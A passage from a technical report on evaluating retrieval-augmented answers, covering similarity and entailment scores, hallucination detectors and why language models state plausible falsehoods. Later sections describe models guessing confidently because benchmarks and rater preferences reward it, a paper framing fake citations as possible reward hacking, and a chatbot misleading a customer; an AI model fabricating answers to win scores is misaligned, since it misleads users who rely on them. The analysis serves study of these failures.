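| "… in 2019" | Entails | Neutral | 0.895 | 0.84 |
| "… on 4 May 2019, after repairs costing £3 million" | Neutral | Entails | 0.405 | 0.50 if the addition is true, 0.39 if false |
| "You can take a 40-tonne truck across now …" | Neutral | Neutral | 0.3 | 0.37 |
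| "No, … did not open …" | Contradicts | Contradicts | 0 | 0.03 |

In the third row, the calculated score is 0.405 whether or not the repairs cost £3 million. The reference does not mention repairs, so neither an entailment model nor a person can learn their cost by comparing the reply with it. CAP still ranked true additions above false ones 69% of the time, which is better than chance. Some false additions presumably conflict with the reference, and the entailment model may have picked up some facts in training. Where neither helps, an evaluator needs information from outside the reference.

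A neutral label can also lower the score of a correct answer. A true reply in quite different words, like the one about the truck, is neutral in both directions. On average, CAP scored such replies lower than answers with a false addition.

CAP did worst on a different pair of classes, ranking true additions above partial answers only 16% of the time, because its formula gives most weight to whether the reply follows from the reference. Yotkova and colleagues count this as a failure, which it is for someone who wants a full answer. But ranking partial answers higher makes sense for someone who only wants to avoid falsehoods, because only the additions need a separate check. The researchers' ordering combines truth with completeness, and they acknowledge that others might choose a different one.

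The test has other limits. The answers are short, in English and mostly machine-written. The researchers chose CAP's two weights using 1,000 examples from the same dataset, which probably gives it some advantage over the scores they didn't tune. They also had people label about 1,000 answers from each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B. CAP's averages again followed the intended order for most pairs of classes. Of the 466 answers in the three false classes, 420 were simply wrong, 29 had a false addition and 17 were contradictions. But the researchers had instructed the models to answer concisely and without elaboration, which left little opportunity for false additions.

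### Facts and similarity in one number

Some evaluation tools combine a check of facts with a similarity score and call the result "correctness". Ragas, a common toolkit for testing RAG systems, has a score of this kind. As Ragas' *Answer Correctness* explains, a language model compares the statements in the generated answer with those in the reference. It counts the statements that appear in both (TP), only in the answer (FP) and only in the reference (FN). The factual part of the score is

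*F*₁ = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)).

In the documentation's example, the reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer is "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". The year appears in both, but Spain appears only in the answer and Germany only in the reference. With one match and two mismatches, *F*₁ = 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5.

Ragas then takes a weighted average of this figure and the similarity between the two texts. An older reference page, Ragas' *Metrics*, gives default weights of 0.75 for facts and 0.25 for similarity. The current page describes the weights as adjustable but does not list the defaults. Evalite's *answerCorrectness*, the documentation for another testing tool, gives the same weights as the older Ragas page. If the two sentences about Einstein have a similarity of 0.9, the combined score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. Including similarity raises the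 score from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the answer puts Einstein's birth in the wrong country.

The effect matters more in a longer answer. Suppose a reference about a medicine contains ten facts, and the answer gets nine right but states the wrong dose. Then TP is 9, and FP and FN are both 1, so *F*₁ is 0.9. With an assumed similarity of 0.97, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.92. The formula gives the dose the same weight as the colour of the tablet. Ragas lets users set a threshold that converts the score to a pass or fail, and this answer would pass at 0.9.

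Another answer gives eight of the ten facts correctly, omits the other two, including the dose, and contains no false statements. TP is 8, FP is 0 and FN is 2, so *F*₁ is 0.89, and with the same similarity the score is 0.91. The answer with the wrong dose scores slightly higher than the one with no dose, although only the wrong dose could lead somebody to take the wrong amount. A true statement that is missing from the reference also counts as an FP, just as a false one does, so the formula is even worse than CAP at separating true additions from false ones.

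Setting the weight of similarity to zero would remove only part of the problem. The factual part would still be an average over statements, so one serious error among enough correct statements would lower the score only slightly. A reader could at least look up which statement failed, which a similarity score does not allow.

### Word overlap as an answer key

Researchers also use similarity scores to decide which answers count as wrong when they test other tools, such as hallucination detectors. A detector tries to predict whether a model's answer is false without seeing the reference. To test detectors, many researchers have labeled the answers using ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores first designed for summaries. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that labeling answers this way often makes detectors look better than they are.

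Their study uses ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that finds the longest series of words occurring in both texts in the same order. It then combines precision and recall, much as BERTScore does. A common rule treats an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the reference is just "4 May 2019" and a system gives a correct 20-word answer that includes the date. All three reference words occur in the answer, so recall is 1, but precision is 3/20. The score is therefore 0.26, and the rule labels the answer false. The wrong answer "4 May 2016" shares two of its three words with the reference, so it scores 0.67 and passes.

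Janiak and colleagues had three people judge each of 200 answers from the model Mistral-7B to questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE caught 96% of the answers the annotators considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by a model judge. These figures overstate how often ROUGE generally fails, because the researchers deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, but they do show that ROUGE mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. In a related experiment, answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold for being counted as correct, whether or not they were.

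A detector that responds to length can therefore do well on ROUGE labels without detecting falsehood. Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability a model assigns to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.85 on one set of Mistral's answers with ROUGE labels but 0.58 with the model judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% fall, but they divide the difference by the lower figure. Divided by the starting value, the fall is 31%, which still takes perplexity from useful to little better than chance. When they repeated sentences in the answers, which added no information, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

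For a second model, Llama 3.1, however, perplexity did about equally well on average under both kinds of label. The performance of semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, also changed little for Llama and fell by about 10% for Mistral. The judge's labels are also imperfect, since more than a quarter of the answers it flagged in the human study were correct.

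The same work contains the best evidence that overlap scores carry some information about truth. Across three question-answering datasets, answers the judge labelled correct had a higher ROUGE score than wrong ones in 83% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model. For BERTScore, the range was 73% to 77%. These results are far better than those in the test by Yotkova and colleagues, probably because the wrong answers differ. When a model can't correctly name a song's writer, it usually gives another name, which shares few words with the reference. In the test by Yotkova and colleagues, Claude Haiku wrote many of the false answers to stay close to a correct one.

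*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* still labels answers partly by overlap. It counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, or if it has a ROUGE-L score above 0.6 and also passes an entailment-based similarity test. The second condition is stricter than the old rule, but the first would still accept "The bridge did not open on 4 May 2019" if the reference were only the date.

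### Damaging texts on purpose

A more direct way to test a score is to take a good text, introduce an error and see whether the score drops. Researchers have done this for years, as *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In GO FIGURE (2021), Gabriel and colleagues inserted increasing numbers of errors into summaries. Two versions of ROUGE frequently failed the test, and sometimes gave the more corrupted summaries higher scores. BUMP (2023) contains 889 pairs of summaries that differ by a single error. People wrote these errors by hand because errors written by models turned out to be systematically different.

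He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran a broad set of such tests on translations, summaries and freely written text, using changes such as removing articles, swapping sentences and negating statements. Most scores passed most tests. BERTScore, however, did not penalise summaries whose endings were missing. As more text was removed, recall fell, but precision rose enough to cancel the loss. A cut-off summary is incomplete but not necessarily false, so this is another case where one score combines two properties.

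For these tests, He and colleagues compared the average score of a set of texts with the average for damaged copies of the same texts. A score can therefore pass the negation test if it drops by a hundredth on average, even when many negated texts still score above unrelated correct ones. BLEU passed every translation test, but it agrees less well with human ratings than newer scores that failed some. He and colleagues recommend combining several scores and do not advise giving up the newer ones.

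Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores reflect how wrong an answer is. They took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers and had a language model add errors in four steps, giving 500 answers including the originals. Scores from the factual part of Ragas, used without the similarity score, correlated closely with the amount of error, at −0.87. Six smaller open models acting as judges reached −0.62 to −0.74.

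One of their examples shows the limits of counting errors. The question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged versions get the date of the Declaration of Independence wrong, and the third also calls Independence Day an unofficial event, but all three still say that the colonies were free of British rule. Only the fourth changes "British" to "Spanish". A score that falls evenly across the four steps measures the amount of damage correctly but gives no special weight to the step that makes the answer wrong.

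### What cheap scores are good for

Similarity scores remain popular because they recognise many paraphrases that exact matching rejects, give the same result every time, and cost little. *SMILE* (Kendre, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for them. It reports that using GPT-4o to evaluate one intermediate version of a video model on a single test cost about $12, which adds up when developers test many versions. The score it proposes needs no calls to GPT-4o and runs about nine times faster.

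SMILE uses a small language model to turn the short reference answer into a full sentence, so that "8" becomes "The conversion rate of an event is 8". It then measures the cosine similarity between this sentence and the reply, and whether the reply contains the original reference or a phrase close to it in meaning, so that "kitten" can match "cat". The second measure gets 70% of the weight. Four of the researchers rated 225 answers about texts, images and videos, and SMILE's correlation with their ratings was 0.79, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.78.

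Most of that success comes from looking for the key phrase. Ordinary sentence similarity had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, while checking whether the reply contained the reference reached 0.59. The test also covers only questions with short factual answers, which have a key phrase to look for. A reply that contains the phrase but denies it, such as "not in Germany", could still do well on the key-phrase part of the score, which matters most.

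Similarity scores can also be informative about whole systems. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranks language models by several scores. An embedding-based similarity score and a claim-based measure of factual correctness had a correlation of 0.83. Someone choosing among dozens of models could reasonably draw up a shortlist with the similarity score, which takes little compute.

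The shortlist might miss a good model, though. GPT-OSS 120B came second in *MÖVE* on factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore. *MÖVE* attributes such gaps mainly to length, because BERTScore penalises long outputs and the factual measure does not. *RECOM* (2026) found a similar effect of length in answers to Reddit questions. BERTScore seemed to separate five models fairly well, with a largest gap of 0.53 standard deviations, but the gap shrank to 0.11 after the researchers adjusted for length.

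### From a good average to a single answer

An average over many answers can be informative even when each score is unreliable. Let π be the share of a system's answers that are true, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average similarity scores of true and false answers. The system's average score is then

π μ₁ + (1 − π) μ₀.

If μ₁ is even slightly larger than μ₀, and both are the same for every system, a system with more true answers has a higher expected average score. Averaging largely cancels out the errors in individual scores.

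Suppose similarity scores average 0.85 for true answers and 0.80 for false ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If system A is right 80% of the time and system B 60%, their expected average scores are 0.84 and 0.83. With 1,000 answers from each, the difference of 0.01 is about four times its standard error, so A will almost certainly have the higher average score.

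If an answer from system B scores 0.85, the average for a true answer, the chance that it is false falls from 40% to only 29%. This is because a true answer is only about 1.65 times as likely as a false one to get that score. A randomly chosen true answer would score above a randomly chosen false one only 76% of the time, which is close to what Janiak and colleagues measured for BERTScore. Testing another million answers would make the ranking of A and B more certain but would not change the 29%.

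The ranking depends on μ₁ and μ₀ being the same for both systems. If B wrote in a style closer to the references, and this raised all its scores by 0.02, its average would be 0.85 and it would overtake A without getting any more answers right. The length effects in *MÖVE* and *RECOM* suggest that such shifts are common.

As Gharsallah and colleagues recount, Honovich and colleagues argued in the 2022 study TRUE that measures of factual consistency should not be tested by how well they agree with human judgments of whole systems. They instead tested scores on individual examples from 11 datasets, where methods based on entailment or on generating and answering questions performed much better than BERTScore. A developer choosing between two systems may only need to know how they perform on average, but someone asking whether a 40-tonne lorry can cross a bridge needs to know whether that particular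 answer is correct.

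## Can closeness to the retrieved documents reveal a fabricated claim?

Closeness to the retrieved documents can reveal a fabricated claim that introduces a subject the documents don't cover, but it is unreliable for detecting a wrong detail in an otherwise faithful answer. The check is attractive because it needs no reference answer. A RAG system has already retrieved its documents, so software can compare each answer with them before anyone reads it.

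### The idea that fabrications drift

Similarity-based detectors assume that an answer drawn from its sources will be closer to them in meaning than a made-up one. Suppose the system has retrieved the council's page about lorries on the Tarnwick Bridge. A reply about medieval ferries would score as clearly different from the page, but a reply that copies the page and changes the weight limit from 40 tonnes to 44 would still score as very close to it.

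In *DELUCIONQA*, Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built an early detector on this assumption. They had ChatGPT answer questions about a Jeep manual from retrieved passages, and labelled 738 of the 2,038 answers as at least partly unsupported, mostly by crowd workers' votes. These errors occurred naturally. For example, ChatGPT invented the voice command "Hey Uconnect" and gave a key fob a range of several hundred feet when the right figure was 66. The detector uses embeddings to compare each sentence of an answer with each retrieved sentence, and flags the answer if any of its sentences has no retrieved sentence with a cosine similarity above 0.6. A variant checks for shared runs of words instead. On macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers, the embedding version reached 69% and the shared-word version 71%, while a coin toss would give about 49%.

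Low word overlap with the source doesn't prove that a claim is fabricated, because a faithful paraphrase may share few words with it. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) measured what share of each answer's three-word sequences also occur in the source, using 15,443 pairs of supported and unsupported answers about company filings. The median was 55% for supported answers and 34% for unsupported ones, but a quarter of the supported answers scored 15% or less, lower than most of the unsupported answers scored. The unsupported answers were also more than twice as long on average (76.5 words against 35.0), so a detector could do quite well on this collection just by counting words.

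Chen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model and found that it missed more of the unsupported answers the further those answers were from the correct one.

### A threshold that catches 95%

A similarity score becomes a detector only when somebody chooses a threshold. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, chose it so as to guarantee that the detector catches at least 95% of unsupported answers, and then counted how many supported answers it wrongly flagged. The detector averages three scores:

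- the cosine distance between the answer and the most similar sentence in the documents
- one minus the probability, according to an entailment model, that the documents entail the answer
- the share of the answer's content words that overlap little with the documents

A method called conformal prediction sets the threshold. It is easiest to follow with the entailment probability alone, where a low value suggests that the answer is unsupported. For the test set HaluEval, Sinha had 629 answers known to be unsupported. The method ranks them from the lowest probability to the highest and uses the 599th value as the threshold. The software then flags every new answer at or below that value. If a new unsupported answer comes from the same population as the 629, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 630 places in the ranking, so the software has at least a 599/630 chance of flagging it,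 or about 95%. In general, with *n* known cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the value in place ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The guarantee no longer holds if the new answers differ from the old ones, for instance because the company has switched to another language model. It also covers only the catch rate, not the false positive rate, which depends on how well the score separates the two groups. *CiteGuard* applies a similar calibration to individual statements and controls the share of unsupported statements among those the system keeps, which is closer to what a reader cares about.

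Sinha posted two versions of the study a day apart in December 2025. The results below for Natural Questions and HaluEval appear in the revised version, and those for the other two datasets come from the first.

| Test set | Origin of the unsupported texts | Supported texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
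| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3, an older model | 50% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported. With a false positive rate of 100%, the detector flags 95 of the unsupported answers and all 900 supported ones, so somebody checking every flagged answer by hand has to read 995. The five answers it doesn't flag are all unsupported, so anyone who took the lack of a flag as a sign of support would be wrong every time.

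### How far the 100% can be trusted

The part of HaluEval that comes with documents is synthetic, although Sinha describes HaluEval's answers as real hallucinations, in contrast to the synthetic ones made by swapping. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, gave ChatGPT a question, the relevant knowledge and the right answer, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The false answer could be at most about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two versions and then picked the more plausible one. In one example from the prompt, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70".

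The 0% and the 100% come from two artificial extremes. A swapped answer is usually about something else, which makes it about as easy to detect as a fabrication can be, while Li and colleagues looked for answers that are hard to detect. Results in ordinary use should fall somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from these two figures.

The right and false answers in HaluEval also differ in length and style. The right answers come from an existing set of questions and are often only a word or two, such as "Conservative", while ChatGPT wrote the false ones. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the false answers tend to be longer. This could even reverse the expected pattern, because a single word doesn't closely resemble any sentence in the documents, while a false answer in a full sentence can repeat much of their wording.

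Another reason for caution is that the false positive rate is exactly 100% for each of the three scores and for their average. The AUROCs were 0.72 for embeddings, 0.81 for entailment and 0.65 for word overlap. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the false positive rates at a catch rate of 95% would be about 79%, 66% and 86%. Real scores need not follow bell curves, and the entailment scores clearly don't, but it is odd that all three rates are 100%.

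The study's stated decision rule adds to the doubt. Higher scores are supposed to indicate a fabrication, but the printed rule flags answers that score at or below the threshold. As written, the rule would flag every supported answer even if the score separated the groups perfectly. It would also have produced 100% on the swapped answers, where Sinha reports 0%, so the mistake may be only in the write-up. The figure still needs to be reproduced independently.

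RAGTruth is better evidence because it contains errors that models made during ordinary tasks, with the unsupported words marked. The 88% figure is based on only 65 supported answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94.5%. Even 77% would make the detector impractical for most purposes.

WikiBio supports much weaker conclusions. About 92% of its biographies contain unsupported claims, leaving only about 19 supported texts. Even if all 19 had been in the test, the interval around 50% would run from roughly 30% to 70%. Sinha also says the WikiBio scores run in the reverse direction, but the study's printed averages do not show this.

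Sinha suggests that training on human preferences has made newer models' errors more convincing, and so harder to detect by similarity. This is plausible, since people tend to prefer answers that sound right. But the evidence comes from comparing different test sets, mainly GPT-3's biographies and ChatGPT's short answers. The two sets differ in task, length and labelling, and only ChatGPT was told to give wrong answers. A proper test would give older and newer models the same questions and documents, and label all their answers the same way.

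### The model judge in the same test

Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini for a one-word verdict on each of 200 HaluEval examples. It wrongly flagged 7% of the supported answers. The reported interval of 3.4% to 13.7% matches seven mistakes in 100 supported answers.

Comparing 7% with 100% overstates the judge's advantage, because the judge caught only 67% of the unsupported answers, while the threshold for the embeddings was set to catch 95%. The revised version lists both figures in one column, as if they applied to the same catch rate. When Sinha relaxed the threshold so that the embeddings also caught 67%, they still wrongly flagged about 78% of the supported answers. In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge would raise 63 false alarms and the embeddings about 700, and each would miss 33 fabrications.

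A detector that flags 78% of supported answers and 67% of unsupported ones does worse than flagging at random. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.72 for embeddings, but we would expect it if the short correct answers looked further from the documents than the longer false ones. The judge's advantage on HaluEval seems real, though part of it may come from how Li and colleagues built the dataset.

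The cost of the judge is also unclear. The revised version lists it as $15 per 1,000 answers, 150 times the cost of the three cheap scores. But an appendix gives a total of about $0.02 for 200 answers, or about $0.10 per 1,000, the same as the cheap scores.

### Why entailment fails on whole documents

Entailment helped CAP compare two short statements, but it failed here. In HaluEval, it did separate the groups on average, with a mean entailment probability of 0.93 for supported answers and 0.41 for unsupported ones. However, the unsupported answers fell into two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1. Catching 95% of them required a threshold of about 0.999, inside the upper cluster. According to Sinha, virtually all the supported answers also scored below that threshold, so they would have been flagged too.

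Such near-certainty is hard to reach when the premise is a whole document, as it is with RAG. With CAP, the model compares one statement with another about the same thing. In a document, the relevant sentence may be one of dozens, or the support may be spread over several sentences, as when a reader works out someone's age from two dates.

A longer answer is more likely to be rejected even when the documents support it, because every sentence must pass and one low score is enough to reject the whole answer. Suppose an entailment model scores a supported sentence above a threshold of 0.999 half of the time. If the scores are independent, an answer of five supported sentences passes only once in 32 times. The same rule should help catch a fabricated sentence in a long answer, but only if the model gives that sentence a low score. A sentence that repeats the document's wording with one figure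 changed may score as high as the sentences around it.

A lower threshold would avoid most of the false alarms. Entailment scores can therefore be useful for catching obvious fabrications, as the AUROC of 0.81 reflects, but they can't be relied on to catch nearly all fabrications.

### Answers that stay close to the question

Other work does find a geometric trace of fabrication. Marín (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, proposes that a model which fails to use its documents tends to echo the question, a pattern he calls semantic laziness. For a question *q*, a retrieved document *c* and a reply *r*, the index is

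SGI = θ(*r*, *q*) / θ(*r*, *c*),

where θ is the angle between two embeddings. A reply at 60° to the question and 40° to the document has an SGI of 1.5, which suggests that it has moved towards the document. With the angles exchanged, the SGI is 0.67.

On 5,000 examples from HaluEval, supported answers averaged an SGI of 1.19 and unsupported ones 0.91. The AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.82 across five embedding models. Unsupported answers scored lower mostly because they were closer to the question. Their greater distance from the document contributed little.

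The index should work best when the question and document are far apart, because the SGI then has more room to vary. The three angles between question, document and reply obey the triangle inequality, so no angle can exceed the sum of the other two. If the question and document are only 20° apart and the reply is 60° from the document, the reply must be between 40° and 80° from the question, and the SGI between 0.67 and 1.33. If the question and document are 50° apart and the reply is still 60° from the document, the SGI can lie anywhere between 0.17 and 1.83. The results fit this prediction, as the AUROC rose from 0.72 in the third of examples with the smallest angles between question and document to 0.83 in the third with the largest. This somewhat limits the index in practice, because a good search tool will often find documents that closely match the question.

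A high SGI doesn't mean an answer is supported. Even among the 10% of sampled answers with the highest SGI, about 65% were unsupported.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that semantic laziness describes fabrication in general. The study relies on HaluEval, where a longer false answer may restate the question simply because it is a full sentence. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.941 on the same test set for the cosine similarity between question and answer. A measure that doesn't use the documents therefore scores higher than the SGI, which suggests that both largely measure how the answers were written. Marín now thinks that a method scoring 95% on HaluEval is most likely detecting traces of the instruction to write something false.

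The two studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. In the later one, the supported answer was closer to the question in 88% to 97% of 500 pairs from HaluEval, the opposite of semantic laziness. With one embedding model, the two answers in a pair had an average cosine similarity of only 0.11, which is surprisingly low given that they answer the same question and ChatGPT wrote them to be confusable. Pairing the answers incorrectly would produce such numbers, though nothing in the study confirms that this happened. The later study's SGI table also repeats figures from the earlier study under different labels. For instance, its row for MiniLM contains the earlier study's average for all five models.

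### Which fabrications distance can catch

In the later study's most informative test, which did not use HaluEval, one person without specialist knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, guessing where necessary. Marín paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 50% expected by chance. An entailment model scored 57.5%. The test relied on one person's false answers and measured closeness to the question rather than to a document, but both measurements use the same kind of embedding.

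The success rate depended heavily on the kind of error. It was 88% in subjects where a false answer tends to describe the wrong mechanism. For example, a guesser asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins and use words such as "chaperones" and "refolding", which belong to another part of biology. The rate was only 57% in subjects where answers follow a fixed template. A false account of a database command can have the same structure and nearly the same vocabulary as a correct one, and be wrong only about what the command does.

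Popular misconceptions are even harder to detect. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions, each with a true answer and a common false one, such as the claim that the Earth's changing distance from the Sun causes the seasons. The SGI had an AUROC of 0.478 on these pairs, no better than chance. Plain cosine similarity to the question scored 0.365, because the misconceptions were usually more similar to the question than the true answers were.

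Distance can therefore catch an answer that belongs to another question, ignores the retrieved documents or uses vocabulary from a different subject. It can't reliably catch a wrong dose, date, name or weight limit in a sentence that otherwise follows the source. Sinha suggests using embeddings as a cheap first filter and sending uncertain cases to a model judge. That would save money on gross errors, but an answer with one altered figure would look like one of the safest in the batch, so the filter would probably never send it to the judge.

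## How does a system that looks up documents come to state a plausible falsehood?

A RAG system can state a plausible falsehood because its search picks passages that resemble the question, and its language model writes text that is likely given those passages. These steps tend to keep the answer on topic, but neither tests whether it is true. The search may return last year's rule or the rule for a different case. The model may combine two rules, fill a gap with a guess, or cite a real page that doesn't support the claim.

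### One refund question, from document to citation

Suppose a company called Ostwick Ferries used to give foot passengers a full refund if they cancelled at least 24 hours before departure. On 1 March 2025 it changed the limit to 72 hours. Passengers with cars must cancel a week ahead. In 2026 a foot passenger asks the company's chatbot, "How late can I cancel and still get a full refund?" The right answer is 72 hours before departure.

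Before anyone asks a question, software splits the company's documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each. The archive still contains the old terms under the heading "Tickets sold before 1 March 2025", but the refund rule comes two pages after that heading. The split puts the heading in one passage and the rule in another, which contains only "Passengers may cancel up to 24 hours before departure for a full refund" and nothing to show that the rule is out of date.

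An embedding model then computes an embedding for every passage, and for the question when it arrives. Because embeddings mostly reflect topic, the old rule and the new one have very similar embeddings.

The software ranks the passages by their similarity to the question and keeps the top few. If the new terms use the phrase "reimbursement of the fare", the old rule may rank first because its wording is closer to the passenger's. The rule for cars may also rank first, since it concerns the same company and the same kind of refund. The chatbot then answers "24 hours" or "a week", and both figures appear in genuine company documents. A date filter would remove the old rule if someone had stored a date with the passage. No filter helps if the current page is wrong, for instance because an employee typed 27 hours instead of 72.

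The search may also return both the old and new terms. Suppose the old terms included a £5 refund fee and the new terms have no fee. The model may write "You can cancel up to 72 hours before departure for a £5 fee", which combines the new limit with the old fee. Both details come from company documents, but the company has never offered that combination.

The passenger may then ask when the money will arrive, which none of the passages covers. The model can still write "Refunds usually take 5 to 10 working days", because sentences like this are common on other companies' websites. If Ostwick takes 30 days, the claim is both fabricated and false. What a model learned in training can even override a passage it received. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of legal research tools, that a model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about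 an exception to it, and so may follow the rule even when the retrieved document contains the exception.

Finally, the system adds citations. A link to the current terms, placed after the sentence about working days, would open a page about refunds that contains nothing about how long they take. This mismatch seems especially likely if a system writes the sentence first and looks for a source afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that one of the tools they tested works this way.

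Checking the reply against the retrieved passages could catch the invented waiting time but, as with the guidebook's misprint, not the 24-hour limit or the typing error. The risk of error also grows with each stage. If each of five stages independently introduces an error for 3% of questions, about 14% of answers contain at least one error.

Companies can be liable for such errors. *New sources of inaccuracy* lists Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a customer, among real cases of harm. Magesh and colleagues note that the airline was found liable for negligent misrepresentation.

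### Why the text is plausible whether or not it is true

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the texts in its training data by minimising the average of −log *p̂*(*x*), where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *x*. The formula has no term for truth, so a true sentence and a false one get similar probabilities if sentences like them are equally common in the training data.

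*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training data contains none. It shows that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Their proof uses the model as a classifier. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training distribution and half randomly chosen false ones. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements, and label it false otherwise. If *m* is the share of the mixture that gets the wrong label, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements, then the probability *e* that the model writes a falsehood satisfies

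*e* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model's statements get the label "valid" and how often statements from the training distribution do. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave too much or too little total probability to statements labeled "valid", rescaling would improve its predictions, and training would make that correction.

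Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone it knows nothing about and cannot answer "I don't know". It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the probability of every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore labels every date invalid, which misclassifies all the true statements and none of the false ones, so *m* is 1/2. No date is labeled "valid", so δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the error rate of a random guess.

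Pretrained models make few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays and refund deadlines do not follow such patterns, so nothing else about a ferry company implies that its refund deadline is 72 hours.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a pretrained model will lack such a fact. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use the facts that appear once to estimate how many don't appear at all. Similarly, if many of the species a biologist records turn up only once, there are probably many more the biologist hasn't seen. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which matter when there is little data. If the model is perfectly calibrated and 20% of birthdays appear once, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training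 examples and 19% with a billion.

This result is about pretrained models, which developers then train further to make them more useful and more truthful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. They argue that models keep guessing after further training partly because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

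Retrieval does not change this incentive. If the search returns nothing about when Ostwick pays its refunds, a test scored this way still favours answering "5 to 10 working days" over admitting that the documents don't cover it.

The proposed remedy is to print the scoring rule in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

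*p* − (1 − *p*) *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. (The 2025 paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.)

### How much the incentives explain

In a later version of the work, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two recent OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini.

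They also tried a simple precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two versions inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the question included the scoring rule, the models scored higher with the precaution at every penalty. Without it, all four had negative scores when the penalty for a mistake was three points, meaning they gave more than one wrong answer for every three right ones, even though the instructions stated the penalty.

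The experiment shows which behaviour different scoring rules favour, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those rules. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the same point about the 2025 paper, which names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but does not separate them empirically.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on such ratings could learn to sound sure even if every public test gave credit for "I don't know".

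Wei Xing, a university researcher, argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that the remedy would make a chatbot worse to use, because it would often decline to answer. Xing adds that estimating how sure a model is takes extra computing, and that users want confident answers to any question. These are good reasons to doubt that companies will adopt the remedy for consumer products. They don't count against the diagnosis, because they add a commercial reward for guessing to the one that tests already give. A lawyer or a doctor may value "I don't know" more than a casual user does.

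Some theorists doubt any remedy can be complete. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the true answer on every possible input. The system that looks up answers in a fixed list can still avoid falsehoods, because when it replies "I don't know", it fails to match the true answer but says nothing false.

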